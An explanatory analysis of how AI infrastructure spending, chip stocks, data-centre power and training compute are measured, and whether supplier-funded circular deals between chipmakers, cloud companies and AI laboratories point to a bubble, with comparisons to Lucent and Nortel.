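Backlog becomes revenue only as the cloud company delivers the computing. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum commitments come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. Delivery can slip, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late.

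### What national accounts count

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces in a period, and statisticians design it to avoid the kind of double counting in the $27 billion example. It excludes purchases of shares because they only change who owns a company, so the chipmaker's $10 billion investment adds nothing to GDP.

When the cloud company buys $7 billion of chips, statisticians record $7 billion of investment. To calculate GDP, they subtract imports, because another country produced those goods. If 80% of the equipment comes from abroad, they subtract $5.6 billion, and the purchase adds $1.4 billion to US GDP. Most of the rest appears in the GDP of places such as Taiwan and South Korea.

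The laboratory's $10 billion payment for computing is harder to classify. If the laboratory uses the computing to serve paying customers, the payment is a business cost, and GDP includes it only through the price those customers pay. If it uses the computing to develop a model, US statisticians generally treat the work as investment in research or software and value it roughly at cost. GDP then includes both the new chips and, over later years, the computing they provide. Counting both is correct because GDP is a gross measure, meaning it doesn't subtract wear on equipment.

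Circular funding doesn't inflate GDP by itself, because the same chips and computing would add as much if an independent investor had paid for them. A partial exception occurs when a supplier overpays for a laboratory's shares and the laboratory overpays for computing in return. The inflated price could then raise the measured value of the laboratory's research, though probably by a small amount compared with the whole economy.

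Circular funding can change how much companies build. Suppose a cloud company buys $7 billion of chips but would have bought only $3 billion without the chipmaker's money. The other $4 billion is real equipment, and GDP records it correctly. An economist would be wrong only to treat all $7 billion as evidence of customer demand for computing.

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Fed economists, tries to estimate AI's contribution to growth by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. It finds that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that the net effect varied a lot between quarters because imports sometimes offset much of the investment. The result depends on which categories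 are counted, and some also cover ordinary office computers or power lines for other industries.

Soto and colleagues also explain that companies' capital expenditure is an imperfect substitute because it includes spending unrelated to AI. Only about a third of the property and equipment on Amazon's books at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear, partly because Amazon also owns warehouses. Capital expenditure also misses more and more AI infrastructure as the cloud companies lease data centres instead of building them. National accounts avoid the leasing problem because they count a server in the United States regardless of who owns it.

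### Counting projects instead of announcements

Fed staff have also estimated data-centre investment by adding up individual projects. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a commercial database of US construction projects from 2003 to September 2025. The database covers buildings and, as far as the researchers could tell, the equipment inside them. It links the phases of a large campus to the overall project, which helps avoid counting the same site twice.

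The planned projects were worth over $1 trillion in September 2025. To estimate how much of that would be spent and when, the researchers looked at about 1,700 earlier projects. Developers had abandoned 33% of them, and the rest took about 11 months on average to move from plan to construction. A $1 billion project then typically took about 19 months to complete.

A $1 billion project costs about $53 million a month if the spending is spread evenly over construction. If there is a one-in-three chance that the developer abandons it, the expected spending is about $35 million a month. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which each planned project survived or failed at random, then added up the spending.

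On average, investment rose from an annual rate of about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. In 90% of simulations, the 2026 figure was between about $240 billion and $450 billion. An annual rate is a quarter's spending multiplied by four, so $370 billion is roughly $92 billion in the quarter.

The researchers checked their results against national accounts by adding spending on data-centre buildings to computer investment above its 2015–2022 trend. This measure closely matched the simulations for the period that official data covered. The 2026 figures were forecasts when the paper came out in December 2025, so the match doesn't confirm them.

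The central estimate for mid-2026 is about half of the $720 billion to $740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend in 2026. The two figures are compatible because the companies' total includes warehouses and foreign sites, while the Fed staff counted only data centres in the United States, whoever was building them. Another tracker, ConstructConnect's *Data Center Report* (2026), lists $78.7 billion of planned projects, but counts only those due to start by the end of the year, which may not go ahead.

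The researchers also estimated how much of the investment is domestic. They assumed that buildings make up 30% of it, all produced in the United States, and that equipment makes up 70%, of which 80% is imported. On these assumptions, 44% of the investment is domestic production, and data centres added about 0.18 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025, compared with 0.41 points before subtracting imports.

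The forecasts become much less certain further ahead. Investment would be about $360 billion a year by the end of 2027 if developers announced new plans at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and about $930 billion if they announced them at twice that pace.

The method is a good check on announcements because it counts projects once and allows for cancellations. Its main weakness is that the historical projects were much smaller, averaging about $100 million, while those announced in 2025 averaged almost $2 billion. Only 169 of the earlier projects were worth over $250 million. The abandonment rate also varied from year to year, between about 20% and 45%. At 45%, average investment would be about 18% lower.

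The simulations also treat each project's failure as mostly independent of the others, but many of the largest data centres depend on the same few laboratories. If OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't pay, developers might abandon several huge projects at once. The true range of outcomes is therefore probably wider than the simulated range, especially on the low side.

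## Counting chips, power and operations instead of dollars

Counting construction projects one at a time avoids double counting, but the total is still in dollars, so a rise in chip prices can look like a rise in computing. Measuring chips, electrical power and arithmetic operations avoids this problem. A chip performs the same number of operations whether its owner's customers, an outside investor or Nvidia paid for it. These measures can show how much computing exists and roughly how much a training run used, but not whether anyone would have bought the chips without help.

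### From chip-hours to operations

To estimate the size of a training run, researchers such as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use this formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The run of 100,000 chips for 90 days used 216 million GPU-hours, or about 778 billion chip-seconds. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 35% of that, the run uses about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This total is the same whether the run cost $302 million or $648 million. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

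The two least certain inputs are the peak speed and the utilisation. Peak speed depends on the number format, because a chip works faster on numbers with fewer digits. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers, and laboratories don't always disclose which format they used. The table gives the size of the example run in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

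| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 35% | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The largest figure is almost seven times the smallest, although the chips and hours are the same. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical utilisation of large runs at 30% to 50%, while Denain and Wu used figures as low as 15%. Careless use of data sheets can add another factor of two, because Nvidia usually advertises a speed that a chip reaches only when it can skip many of the numbers in a calculation.

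If a developer publishes the details of its model, researchers can estimate the number of operations used in training without knowing what hardware it used. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers), two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters that trained once on 45 trillion tokens would use 6 × 10¹² × 4.5 × 10¹³, or 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). But many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 100 billion at a time, the figure would be a tenth as large.

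When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training computation it knows. This overestimates the computation used by a laboratory with unusually efficient methods. Epoch AI labels its estimates by their likely error, which is a factor of 3 for the best, 10 for the middle group and 31 for the most speculative. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the most speculative group.

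Researchers also have to decide which operations to count. The EU, whose law sets a FLOP threshold, counts computing that adds to a model's abilities. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, even for samples it discards, but exclude safety tests and experiments that only inform its staff. If the example laboratory used another 50 million GPU-hours to generate private training data at the same utilisation, its total would rise from 2.7 × 10²⁶ to about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

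### Chips sold

To estimate compute across the whole industry, researchers usually start from chip sales. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these peak speeds, partly because chips differ in memory and networking.

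Chipmakers seldom publish the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for Nvidia's chips starts from revenue. It uses executives' comments to split Nvidia's computing revenue among chip types, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. Because the count is derived from revenue, it still includes the distortions of circular financing.

Suppose a laboratory buys 100,000 chips that normally cost $30,000 each. It pays $36,000 each because the chipmaker is overpaying for the laboratory's shares. If the chipmaker doesn't deduct the overpayment, it reports $3.6 billion of revenue, and a researcher who divides by $30,000 counts 120,000 chips. If the laboratory instead pays $30,000 each and receives warrants from the chipmaker worth 15% of the price, the chipmaker reports $2.55 billion and the researcher counts 85,000 chips.

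Researchers can sometimes check their estimates against a company's own count. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Errors this small suggest that hidden discounts hadn't badly distorted the estimates of Nvidia's chip shipments.

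Estimates for other companies have been much worse. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed a figure. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, mostly because it now thought Google had switched to newer chips sooner than it had assumed. Epoch AI generally gives a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

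A chip count based on factory capacity can still depend on dollar figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components, for example, uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many silicon wafers the company made.

Chips also take time to start work after the chipmaker records a sale, because server makers have to build them into servers and cloud companies have to install those in buildings with power. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation took three months, about 16 million of them were operating, and if it took six months, about 12 million were. So a fifth to two-fifths of the capacity sold may not have been running yet. This doesn't prove that companies bought too many chips, because any industry that triples its stock in a year will have many recent deliveries.

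The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year on average since 2022. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These shares also depend on dollars, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners allocates Nvidia's sales partly by analysts' estimates of what each company spent. Ownership is defined loosely too, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* may assign chips to a technology company even when outside investors own part of them through a special-purpose company.

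### Data centres seen from above

Satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's accounts. AI chips produce so much heat that most data centres need large cooling machines outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains how to count the machines and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside can draw. Researchers who know which chips the owner was buying at the time can then convert that power into H100-equivalents. Air-quality permits, which list backup generators, provide a check on the power estimate.

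Estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Six estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers first estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious external fans.

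Power is also an imperfect measure of computing, as the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database show.

| Site | User or owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
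| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. For a similar reason, computing capacity has grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since 2024 (about 2.3 times a year), while its computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year).

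Counting sites also prevents a common kind of double counting. Crusoe developed the Abilene campus, Oracle runs it as a cloud provider, and OpenAI uses it. Adding up the capacity that each company announced could count the same 824 megawatts three times, for a total of almost 2,500.

In December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing (range 30% to 79%). Its 99 sites have room for 15.7 gigawatts of computers, and such sites typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. Epoch AI calculates each site's cost by multiplying its power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, not by recording actual spending, so comparing a site's cost with its power can't show whether the owner overpaid.

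Other researchers can't easily repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately. Most public figures therefore come from Epoch AI, whose separate databases reuse each other's estimates.

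### What the laboratories use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five developers at the end of 2025. It combines chip sales and satellite images with companies' statements, because neither sales nor images show directly which developer is using the chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
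| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two sites |

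The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and other content. Epoch AI calls its estimate of Meta's split "vibe-sy". The OpenAI figure would be just over one million if the company's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI considers unlikely.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratories in most of the large circular deals, together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That is 18% of the world's operating stock if chips take three months to install and 24% if they take six. Even if suppliers had paid for all of that computing, it would have been a minority of the world's AI chips. The share has probably risen since, because both laboratories were growing faster than the industry. It also excludes chips at supplier-backed neoclouds that rent to other customers.

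Even these figures depend on accounting choices. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI counts that computing as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch AI leaves out the computing that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. This choice could change a lab's total by 10% to 25%.

A laboratory's total capacity is also a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and development and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The example run would have occupied 100,000 H100s, about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year. Outsiders who know only the fleet's size can't tell whether OpenAI's largest run was half the size of the example run or five times as large.

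### Comparing physical and financial figures

OpenAI is the best company for testing whether physical and financial figures agree, because its power capacity and spending are both roughly known. The financial method divides a laboratory's estimated annual rate of computing spending at the end of a year by the price of running one H100-equivalent all year. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour for 8,760 hours, that would rent about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

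| OpenAI's computing | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |

The two methods differ by 32% for 2024 but only 6% for 2025. The close match for 2025 is some evidence that OpenAI paid about the market price for its computing, but it could still have received a substantial discount from Microsoft or other suppliers. If OpenAI paid 25% less per hour than the model's price, its spending would have rented 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which is within the range estimated from power.

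Anthropic's figures don't agree nearly as well. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but had about 74% of OpenAI's power at the end of the year. Based on the average of each company's estimated computing capacity at the start and end of 2025, Anthropic paid about $1.10 per H100-equivalent hour and OpenAI about $1.75.

Several things could explain the gap. Anthropic uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. If most of its capacity arrived late in the year, its true average capacity was smaller and its price higher. Part of the gap could also come from a discount linked to Amazon's and Google's investments, but these figures aren't enough to distinguish such a discount from the effect of cheaper chips.

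The power figure for Anthropic might also be wrong, since it comes from a memo in which OpenAI argued to investors that it had a lead in computing (Quartz, 2026). But OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and a higher figure would make the gap larger.

At one site, an estimate based on spending would probably have overstated computing capacity by more than a factor of two. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October 2026. Those chips are probably Nvidia's Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100s, which puts the price at roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. A researcher who knew only the payment and assumed a price of $2 would have estimated 630,000 H100-equivalents.

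Spending can also understate the growth of AI computing, as it did by a wide margin in 2025. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure that year was about 1.7 times its 2024 level, but the world installed 2.7 times as much new computing as in 2024. Newer chips did more work per dollar, and AI probably took a larger share of the companies' budgets.

Rising prices make the same comparison harder for 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, about three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI inferred that OpenAI's capacity would more than triple if new chips kept getting cheaper to use. But rental prices had risen about 30% by May. If OpenAI paid 30% more for each unit of computing, three times the money would buy only 2.3 times as much. Its long-term contracts probably protect it from much of that increase, so the true growth in capacity may lie between these two estimates.

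## Whether circular deals signal a bubble

Critics often cite circular deals as proof that AI is a bubble, and whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "bubble." The chips that suppliers' money helped to buy are real, but the industry may have paid too much for them or bought more than users will ever pay for.

### What would prove the critics wrong

A bubble is the part of an asset's price that its future earnings can't justify. Wang and Chen write this as:

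price = fundamental value + bubble

Fundamental value is the cash an asset is expected to earn, discounted for delay and risk. Nobody can observe it directly, so a critic who only says that prices are "too high" can never be proved wrong. A useful claim has to specify an asset, a date and a level of earnings.

Anthropic's last private valuation, from May 2026, was $965 billion. If its investors want a 10% annual return, the company has to be worth about $1.55 trillion by May 2031. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $62 billion. At an assumed profit margin of 25%, that requires $249 billion of revenue, or about 3.7 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to grow by about 30% a year for five years. Anyone who thinks $965 billion was a bubble price is predicting that Anthropic will fall well short of results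 like these.

One company's result can't settle the matter, though. If a laboratory has an even chance of being worth $3 trillion or nothing, $1 trillion isn't an unreasonable price, even if the laboratory later fails. The claim is easier to test on a group of companies. For example, a critic could predict that the ten most valuable AI companies of 2026 will together earn less than half the profit that their prices required by 2031.

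Companies can overbuild, meaning that they build more capacity than users will pay for at a price that covers its cost, even if every share is fairly priced. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions. Each company spends more to improve its own chance of winning, but ignores the damage to its rivals' chances. The model puts investment at about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, which makes a third of the spending excess, and at about three times that level when demand responds less to price. These figures come from fitting the model to company accounts and disclosed deals, and they depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market.

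A single large bankruptcy wouldn't prove there was a bubble either. If OpenAI failed because its users had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more chips and could rent the ones OpenAI had used.

The argument from circular deals to a bubble has four parts:

1. Suppliers fund a material share of the demand for AI computing.
2. That demand would vanish without their money.
3. Revenue from final users will not cover the cost of the computing.
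4. When that becomes clear, the losses will spread through the industry and to its lenders.

Only the claim about users' revenue is essential to the case for a bubble. If users pay enough, it hardly matters who funded the chips, and if they don't, share prices are too high even if no supplier invested in a customer. The claims about funding explain why investors might not have noticed that prices were too high, and the claim about spreading losses explains why other people should care.

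### How much demand suppliers fund

The 14 deals that the IMF reviewed in October 2026 included $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. Hyperscalers were the leading investors, and the companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt, according to Stan.

| Funding counted | Amount | Share of the $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $300 billion | 21% |
| Equity and the recipients' debt | $620 billion | 44% |
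| Equity and all debt | $950 billion | 68% |

None of these ratios measures the share that suppliers funded, because banks and bond investors with nothing to sell to the laboratories may have lent most of the debt. If suppliers provided $200 billion of the equity and guaranteed $80 billion of the recipients' debt, the share would be 20%. The IMF picked these deals because they were circular, so the ratios can't be applied to the rest of the industry.

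In November the IMF put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). This total is close to the October figures, so it is weak evidence that circular financing grew much in a month.

A BIS study from October 2026 is better evidence because it covers a much wider sample. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the study looked at 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI companies. Other AI companies provided 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025. Investment between a supplier and its customer made up 46.4% of investment between AI companies by value but only 16.1% by number of investments, so circular deals tended to be larger. Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that about a quarter of all the money invested in AI companies came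 from a supplier or a customer.

This still measures where AI companies' capital came from, not how much of their spending it covered. Established companies such as Google and Meta pay for most of their computing from their own profits.

Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that about 15% of Nvidia's sales the next year would come from circular deals. The research firm New Street estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would lead to about $35 billion of chip purchases or lease payments. The two estimates measure different things. A bank that counts every sale to a funded customer as circular would count the full $35 billion, although Nvidia provided only 29% of it. Goldman's figure is within the 7% to 20% range implied by Nvidia's share purchases in the first nine months of its 2027 financial year, but this may be a coincidence.

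Suppliers therefore do fund a material share of demand, and a large share of demand from the laboratories. They don't fund most of it.

### What buyers would do without the money

If a supplier stopped funding its customers, its sales would fall only if the remaining orders were for fewer chips than it could make. Suppose a chipmaker can make 100 chips, and 20% of its orders depend on its own money. If buyers want 130 chips, orders for 104 remain after the funding stops, and the chipmaker still sells out. If buyers want only 105, orders for 84 remain and sales fall by 16%.

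In 2026 the industry looked more like the first case. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term computing, rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, and Nvidia expected to be short of supply until at least January 2028. Nvidia's sales in 2026 would probably have been nearly as high without its investments, though it might have had to accept lower prices.

Orders placed during a shortage can overstate demand, however. Wang and Chen point out that customers may order twice when they expect to receive only part of what they ask for, and those extra orders disappear once supply catches up. If buyers who wanted 105 chips ordered 130, the chipmaker would think it was in the first case when it was in the second. Rental prices are better evidence than orders, because a customer who pays for an hour of computing usually means to use it.

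Laboratories might also replace suppliers' money with money from other investors. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, public buyers alone paid more for its shares than its first year of computing commitments would cost. Some of them may have bought because Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were buying too, but there were enough public buyers that Anthropic would almost certainly have raised a great deal even if those companies had not invested.

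The case for OpenAI is much weaker. Suppliers provided up to two-thirds of its March 2026 funding round, and it probably couldn't have gotten its Ohio site on the same terms without Nvidia's credit. Any demand that would vanish without this support is probably at OpenAI and at neoclouds whose landlords relied on guarantees.

Circular funding therefore probably affects who gets scarce chips more than how many the industry buys. That would no longer be true once the shortage ended, which is around when many of the largest commitments begin.

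### Whether users will pay enough

The consulting firm Bain estimated in 2026 that AI would need to be a $6 trillion-a-year market by 2031 to sustain the build-out, but it expects today's uses to reach only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion (cited in Francis). The remaining $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from products that barely exist yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. This table shows how fast that revenue would have to grow to reach Bain's figures in five years.

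| Market in 2031 | Multiple of the two laboratories' revenue | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | 11 | 62% |
| $1.8 trillion | 17 | 75% |
| $6 trillion | 56 | 123% |

The calculation is too hard on the industry because the two laboratories are only part of the AI market. Their combined revenue more than tripled in a year, from about $8 billion to $27 billion a quarter, which is faster than the last row requires. But nearly all the increase came from Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50%, which is too slow for any row. Keeping up the required pace for five more years is also much harder than doing so for one, because a company that already serves most large businesses has fewer new customers left to find.

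Bain's $6 trillion is the revenue that would sustain construction at the planned pace, though it is often misread as the revenue that investors need to get their money back. In 2025 Bain estimated that $2 trillion would be needed by 2030, based on about $500 billion a year of capital spending, so it assumed that companies can keep spending about a quarter of their revenue on construction. If Bain used the same ratio in 2026, $6 trillion corresponds to $1.5 trillion a year of construction, close to the $1.6 trillion that, according to Wang and Chen, Goldman Sachs projects for 2031. If revenue grows more slowly, companies can build less, and they then need less revenue to sustain construction. A shortfall against Bain's figure is good evidence that the planned growth in construction won't happen, but it doesn't show that the existing data centres will lose money.

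#### The payback condition

Wang and Chen's payback condition is closer to the question of a bubble. It requires that each year:

AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × invested capital

Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, Epoch AI's standard figure. Its owner expects it to last six years, pays $1.5 billion a year for power, staff and maintenance, and needs a 10% return. The first year's revenue must cover $6.3 billion of depreciation, $1.5 billion of running costs and a $3.8 billion return, so it must be at least $11.6 billion. If the site lasts only three years, the minimum rises to $18.0 billion. The calculation overstates the cost somewhat because buildings outlast chips.

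For the whole industry, the formula as written leaves out chips bought in earlier years, whose cost must also be recovered, but it can still show how much more revenue one year of construction requires. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. If three-quarters of that went to AI, it would pay for about 14 gigawatts, which would need about $170 billion a year in new computing revenue.

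OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $75 billion over the year to the third quarter. If both spent 58% of that on computing, as Anthropic did, cloud companies got about $44 billion, roughly a quarter of what they needed. The rest would have to come from other cloud customers, Google's and Meta's own products, or later growth. The four companies' new data centres didn't yet pay for themselves, but many were still under construction or had only just opened. The shortfall proves a bubble only if revenue stops growing before covering it.

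#### The verdict of a bubble study

Wang and Chen propose five kinds of evidence for diagnosing a bubble. An analyst would identify which companies actually depend on AI, estimate their fundamental value, test whether their share prices are growing explosively, measure hype and new share sales, and check the payback condition. The analyst would then class each segment of the industry as a buildout, a boom, a bubble risk or a fragile bubble.

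The price test measures whether a price tends to rise faster the higher it already is. This is a known sign of a bubble, but sales in a young industry can grow the same way. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so the test might well have indicated a bubble in its shares even if they were fairly priced. Wang and Chen acknowledge the problem and suggest testing prices relative to revenue.

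As of May 2026, they concluded that AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw the most danger in private laboratories with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres. They thought the leading chipmakers had much better support from revenue and profits.

This is a reasonable reading of the available evidence, but the paper proposes tests without running them. One of its hypotheses is that bubble risk rises when companies justify spending by expected demand from customers who themselves depend on continued AI spending. If that is right, the paper's distinction between safe and risky segments is weaker, because chipmakers' revenue comes partly from the laboratories and data centres that Wang and Chen worry about. A chipmaker's sales therefore don't independently support its share price.

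### How one laboratory's shortfall could spread

Suppose a chipmaker expects to sell a laboratory $40 billion of chips next year at a gross margin of 70%. It also owns $30 billion of the laboratory's shares and guarantees $20 billion of its rent. The table's responses to a shortfall are invented.

| Effect on the chipmaker | Laboratory's revenue is 20% below plan | 40% below plan | Laboratory fails |
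|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders cancelled | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Gross profit lost on them | $7 billion | $14 billion | $28 billion |
| Fall in the value of its shares | $12 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion |
| Paid under the guarantee | Nothing | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Total loss | $19 billion | $37 billion | $68 billion |
| Loss if it had only sold chips | $7 billion | $14 billion | $28 billion |

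The shares fall by more than the revenue because their price depends on expected growth. In the last column, the landlord finds a new tenant who covers half of the guaranteed rent. In every case, the chipmaker loses about two and a half times as much as a supplier that only sold chips.

The chipmaker could underestimate this danger if it looked at each exposure separately. If the three losses were independent and each had a 10% chance, all three would happen together one time in a thousand. The risk is "wrong-way" because a single shortfall causes all three losses, which makes the chance closer to one in ten.

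The losses would reach other companies. Vamvakidis and Wu explain that stress at a company that received investment would also weaken the debt behind the deals. A cloud company that had borrowed against the laboratory's contract would have buildings without a tenant. Stan reports that a handful of the recipients hold most of the financing and the revenue promises, so few others could make up for one that fails. In the BIS model, one company's failure could cascade through the chain of stakes and debts, especially if the network is concentrated.

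How far the losses would spread depends on who holds them. Nvidia could bear the $68 billion in the example, since it had net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone. Microsoft and Google also have large profits from other businesses. Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* notes that the group of companies at the centre is small, and that Nvidia's market value at the start of 2026 was larger than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China. Oracle is more exposed, because OpenAI accounted for up to 57% of its backlog in late 2025 and it borrows heavily to build. Its shares fell by about 30% in the last quarter of that year as investors worried about this. Neoclouds have fewer resources to absorb losses.

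Officials became more concerned during 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin, that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". They also noted that share prices had run far ahead of the prices of AI companies' debt, a sign that lenders were less optimistic than shareholders. In April the IMF still thought the effect of circular financing on stability "appears modest currently". In June the BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing", as Fortune (2026) reported. By October the IMF had named an AI correction as one of the three main market risks.

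The main change was in borrowing. Hyperscalers issued less than 1% of the world's investment-grade bonds in 2024 and 10% by October 2026, Stan reports. Lee cites Morgan Stanley's count of about $450 billion of AI-related bonds by early September, twice the total for all of 2025. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) adds that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements fund a rising share of AI construction. Borrowing spreads the loss from a bad investment beyond a company's shareholders to pension funds, insurers and banks. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned in October that if earnings fell short, the hyperscalers' debts and the world's large holdings of US shares could produce "a far-reaching shock" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*).

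The claim that losses would spread is therefore better supported than it was a year earlier, but how likely the first loss is remains a separate question.

### Lucent and Nortel

Around 2000, telecoms equipment makers lent money to new phone and internet companies that bought their equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8.1 billion of financing by late 2000. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had promised about $3.1 billion, of which customers owed $1.4 billion. Many of these customers went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002.

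Measured against revenue, Nvidia's guarantees are about as large as Lucent's promises were.

| | Lucent, 2000 | Nortel, 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support promised to customers | $8.1 billion | $3.1 billion | Up to $118 billion of guarantees |
| Yearly revenue | About $34 billion | About $30 billion | $463 billion, at the October quarter's rate |
| Support as a share of revenue | 24% | 10% | 25% |

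Nvidia also held $109.7 billion of other companies' shares, which brings its total to 49% of a year's revenue. But some of those companies are not customers, and most of the guarantees take effect only as buildings open over several years.

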